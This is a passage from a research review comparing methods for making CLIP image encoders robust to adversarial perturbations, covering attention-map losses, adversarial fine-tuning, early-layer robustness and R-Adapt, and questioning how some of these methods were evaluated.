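| Both terms, using cosine distance | 29.6% | 45.0% |
| Both terms, using the sum of absolute differences | 29.5% | 45.1% |

L₁, which directly corrects the shifted attention map, added only 2.3 points of robust accuracy, while L₂, which uses only clean images, added another 10.3. If the shifted map caused the errors, we would expect L₁ to bring most of the improvement. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from preserving what CLIP had already learned.

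However, Yu and colleagues didn't test L₂ without L₁. Together, the two terms pull the new model's clean and adversarial maps toward the same target, and so toward each other, which may stabilize the map more than L₁ does alone. Training with L₂ alone would show whether the adversarial map matters.

The last three rows are nearly identical to the first, so steadying a map doesn't automatically make CLIP more robust. The Grad-CAM result is no better than training with the classification loss alone, although Yu and colleagues present it as comparable to PMG-AFT. One possible explanation is that the other maps and distances produce much smaller numbers, so weights of 0.08 and 0.05 give them almost no influence on training. The paper doesn't report tuning the weights separately for these versions.

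Yu and colleagues' loss compares dot products without rescaling the maps, so training with it may preserve the strength of a match as well as its location in the image. For example, an attack that lowered every patch's match with "dog" by the same amount would increase L₁ even if the dog remained the brightest region.

A direct test would be to record CLIP's attention weights on a clean image and impose them while the network processes the adversarial version. If the correct label returned, the change in attention must have caused much of the error. Researchers could also impose the adversarial image's weights on the clean image and check whether the label became wrong. Without such a test, a stable attention map could be either a cause of robustness or a result of it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) leaves this question open. After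 its fine-tuning, attention maps of adversarial images resembled those of clean images, but the paper shows this only through examples.

### Clearer maps after adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning can sharpen heat maps without any loss term for attention. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, trained CLIP's image encoder so that the vector of an altered image stayed close to the original encoder's vector for the unaltered image. The method needs no captions or labels. For each image x, training minimizes the largest value, over allowed perturbations δ, of

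½‖E[f(x + z + δ)] − I‖² − h(δ),

where f is the new encoder, I the original vector, z weak random noise, E the average over that noise, and h a penalty on the perturbation.

This training should make gradient maps cleaner, as a small example shows. Suppose the matching score changes at rates of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 per unit of change in three pixels. If each pixel may change by at most 0.01, the score can change by up to about 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.008. Reducing this worst case means reducing the sum of the absolute gradients, which tends to push many small gradients toward zero while leaving a few large ones. Gong and colleagues derive an approximate version of this result, using a smoothed penalty.

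They tested the maps on ImageNet images with object outlines. The table shows how often a map's highest value fell inside the object for a Base model with 16-pixel patches.

| Map | Original CLIP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel gradients | 25.8% | 71.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 51.0% | 74.0% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.6% | 87.4% |

The gain was very large for plain gradients but less than one point for Grad-ECLIP, which already located the object well. If fine-tuning had moved the encoder's focus from the background to the object, all three maps would probably have improved substantially. More likely, the original encoder already used the object in most of these images, and fine-tuning mainly removed noise from the gradients.

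Fine-tuning also made the maps more stable. When Gong and colleagues added faint random noise to the images, the Grad-CAM maps from before and after were 70.6% similar for the original CLIP and 98.6% similar for the fine-tuned version. But the same training also reduces the encoder's sensitivity to small pixel changes, so we can't conclude that the steadier maps caused the robustness.

Gong and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning improved a Large model's robust accuracy on 13 datasets absent from the fine-tuning. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, the original model's accuracy was zero. Fine-tuning with perturbation limits of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 raised it to 7.1%, 21.5% and 33.1% respectively, but lowered clean accuracy from 73.0% to 70.1%, 67.1% and 61.0%. Even the weakest training visibly improved the gradient maps, but it gave little protection against the larger perturbations.

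Clearer maps can accompany worse recognition. In another comparison, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned two Large models on COCO, one with captions and one without. The highest plain gradient fell inside the object in 49.1% of images for the model trained with captions, compared with 28.9% for the other. But the model trained with captions had lower average clean accuracy, 48.9% compared with 57.5%. The researchers suggest that the limited captions damaged its ability to generalize.

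Adversarial fine-tuning also didn't fully remove the high-norm tokens in plain background areas. An encoder can therefore become more robust and still have the tokens that proponents of background storage emphasize.

### Robustness in the first layers

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that much of an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP model's robustness comes from the parts near its input, where attention can't yet depend on a detailed understanding of the scene. They replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP model with the corresponding fine-tuned parts, one after another from the input upward, and measured clean and robust accuracy after each replacement.

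On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, the ordinary model's robust accuracy was zero at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Using FARE's version of only the layer that turns pixels into patch tokens raised it to 55.0%. Using FARE's first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little. FARE's patch layer was less sensitive than the original to fine detail, where adversarial perturbations often lie, and more sensitive to broad shapes.

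The first attention layer changed less obviously. Ordinary CLIP's maps followed object outlines and textures, while FARE's highlighted bright or blank areas, often in the background. To measure how much the layer depended on the image, Nie and colleagues compared its outputs for different photographs. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 for ordinary CLIP, 0.985 for FARE and 0.98 for TeCoA, which trains the encoder to match adversarial images with their correct class names. In the fine-tuned models, the layer's output was almost the same whatever the photograph showed. The network could still recognize the image because each patch token's original content also bypasses the attention layer.

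Nie and colleagues think white areas provide a stable reference because a small perturbation changes them little in relative terms. A white pixel also can't get any brighter, which halves the range of possible changes. But similar outputs don't prove that the attention weights were similar, since a layer's outputs could also stay nearly constant because its value vectors had changed.

#### What individual heads contribute

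The researchers used Shapley values to estimate how much each head in FARE's first attention layer contributed to robust accuracy. A head's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when that head joins the others, over every order in which the heads could join:

φ(h) = average of [v(S and h) − v(S)],

where S is the set of heads that joined before h and v is the accuracy with only those heads active.

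Suppose accuracy is 0% without heads A and B, 40% with only A, 2% with only B and 34% with both. Head A adds 40 points if it is added first and 32 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 36. Head B adds 2 points if it is added first and removes 6 if it is added second, so its value is −2. The two values sum to 34, the accuracy with both heads.

In FARE, the heads with the highest values attended strongly to white regions. A small minority had slightly negative values and showed more diffuse patterns that followed the meaning of the scene, as in ordinary CLIP. Nie and colleagues call this causal evidence that suppressing textures and attending to stable regions produces robustness. The values measure the effect of adding or removing heads, but they don't show which property of a helpful head matters. A head that attends to white regions may also differ in the information it passes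 on from those regions.

#### A fixed output in place of attention

Nie and colleagues then imitated these early changes without changing CLIP's parameters. Their method, R-Adapt, slightly blurs the input and replaces some or all of the first attention layer's output h with a fixed set of vectors A:

new output = αA + βh.

The simplest version obtains A by passing a plain white image through ordinary CLIP. A second passes the white image through FARE instead, and a third learns A from 2,000 adversarial images. The table shows averages over 16 datasets, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

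| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Text-guided training | 56.3% | 50.2% |
| R-Adapt, output from ordinary CLIP | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, output from FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt, learned output | 67.0% | 57.2% |

With the output from FARE, β is zero, so the first attention layer adds the same vectors for every image. Clean accuracy fell by only 5.3 points, even with the blur, so most recognition doesn't require image-dependent attention in that layer. The effect varied by dataset. Fixing the output without blurring left clean accuracy almost unchanged on Caltech256 but lowered it from 54.8% to 42.2% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

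On Caltech256, the fixed output alone gave 44.2% robust accuracy, blurring alone gave 57.5%, and the two together gave 82.5%. Blurring therefore contributes at least as much as changing attention.

The replacement experiment also suggests why ordinary adversarial fine-tuning reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, which was used to train FARE, replacing early layers raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers102, which was not, both declined as the researchers replaced more of the later layers. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the later layers too specific to the training images, so it is better to leave them unchanged.

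#### Doubts about the attack

The robust accuracies in the tests by Nie and colleagues are surprisingly high. FARE lost only 3.4 points at a perturbation limit of 4/255. When Gong and colleagues tested a FARE model trained with the same limit, its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 32.4%. The two groups used partly different datasets, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Nie and colleagues don't state whether they computed new perturbations for each defended model. If they reused perturbations made for ordinary CLIP, replacing an early layer or blurring could have disrupted those perturbations without making the model hard to attack. Xing and colleagues note that attacks designed with a particular defense in mind have overcome other test-time defenses. Repeating the replacement experiment with new perturbations at every step would settle this. Until then, the evidence that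 early layers change during fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence that they supply nearly all the robustness.

### Measuring focus and robustness in the same encoders

Yu and colleagues tried to keep the final attention map on what the text names, while Nie and colleagues examined attention in the first layer. Filtering a perturbation near the input could prevent errors and keep the final map stable, even if no later layer had learned to keep attention stable.

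Where FARE seems to focus depends on the layer examined. Nie and colleagues found that its first attention layer often favored blank background areas. But in Gong and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps for FARE, the highest value fell inside the object in 70.1% of images. A robust encoder can apparently attend to the background in an early layer and still base its prediction mostly on the object.

Gong and colleagues also come closest to measuring foreground focus and robust accuracy together. Their method put the highest Grad-CAM value inside the object in 74.3% of images, 4.2 percentage points more than FARE. With perturbations limited to 4/255, their method's robust accuracy was 33.1%, compared with 32.4% for FARE. But the accuracy tests used a Large model, while the main map tests used a Base model, and the paper doesn't specify which model was used for this map comparison. Even if both measurements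 came from the same encoders, two similar methods are too few to establish a relationship between focus and robustness.

Stability under small pixel changes also didn't carry over to other difficult images. Jia and colleagues tested six CLIP models adversarially fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA. The models averaged 34.2% on unusually difficult photographs and 31.6% on objects with misleading printed or handwritten words, both lower than ordinary CLIP's scores. Their heat maps were smoother than ordinary CLIP's but still responded to the added words.

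A better comparison would take one encoder, fine-tune it with several perturbation limits, and measure object focus and robust accuracy at every stage. It would also use masking tests alongside heat maps, because adversarial fine-tuning changes the gradients that many maps use. Researchers could also perturb only the object or only an equally large area of background. If perturbing the background changed the label as easily as perturbing the object, a map centered on the object would be a poor guide to where the encoder is vulnerable.
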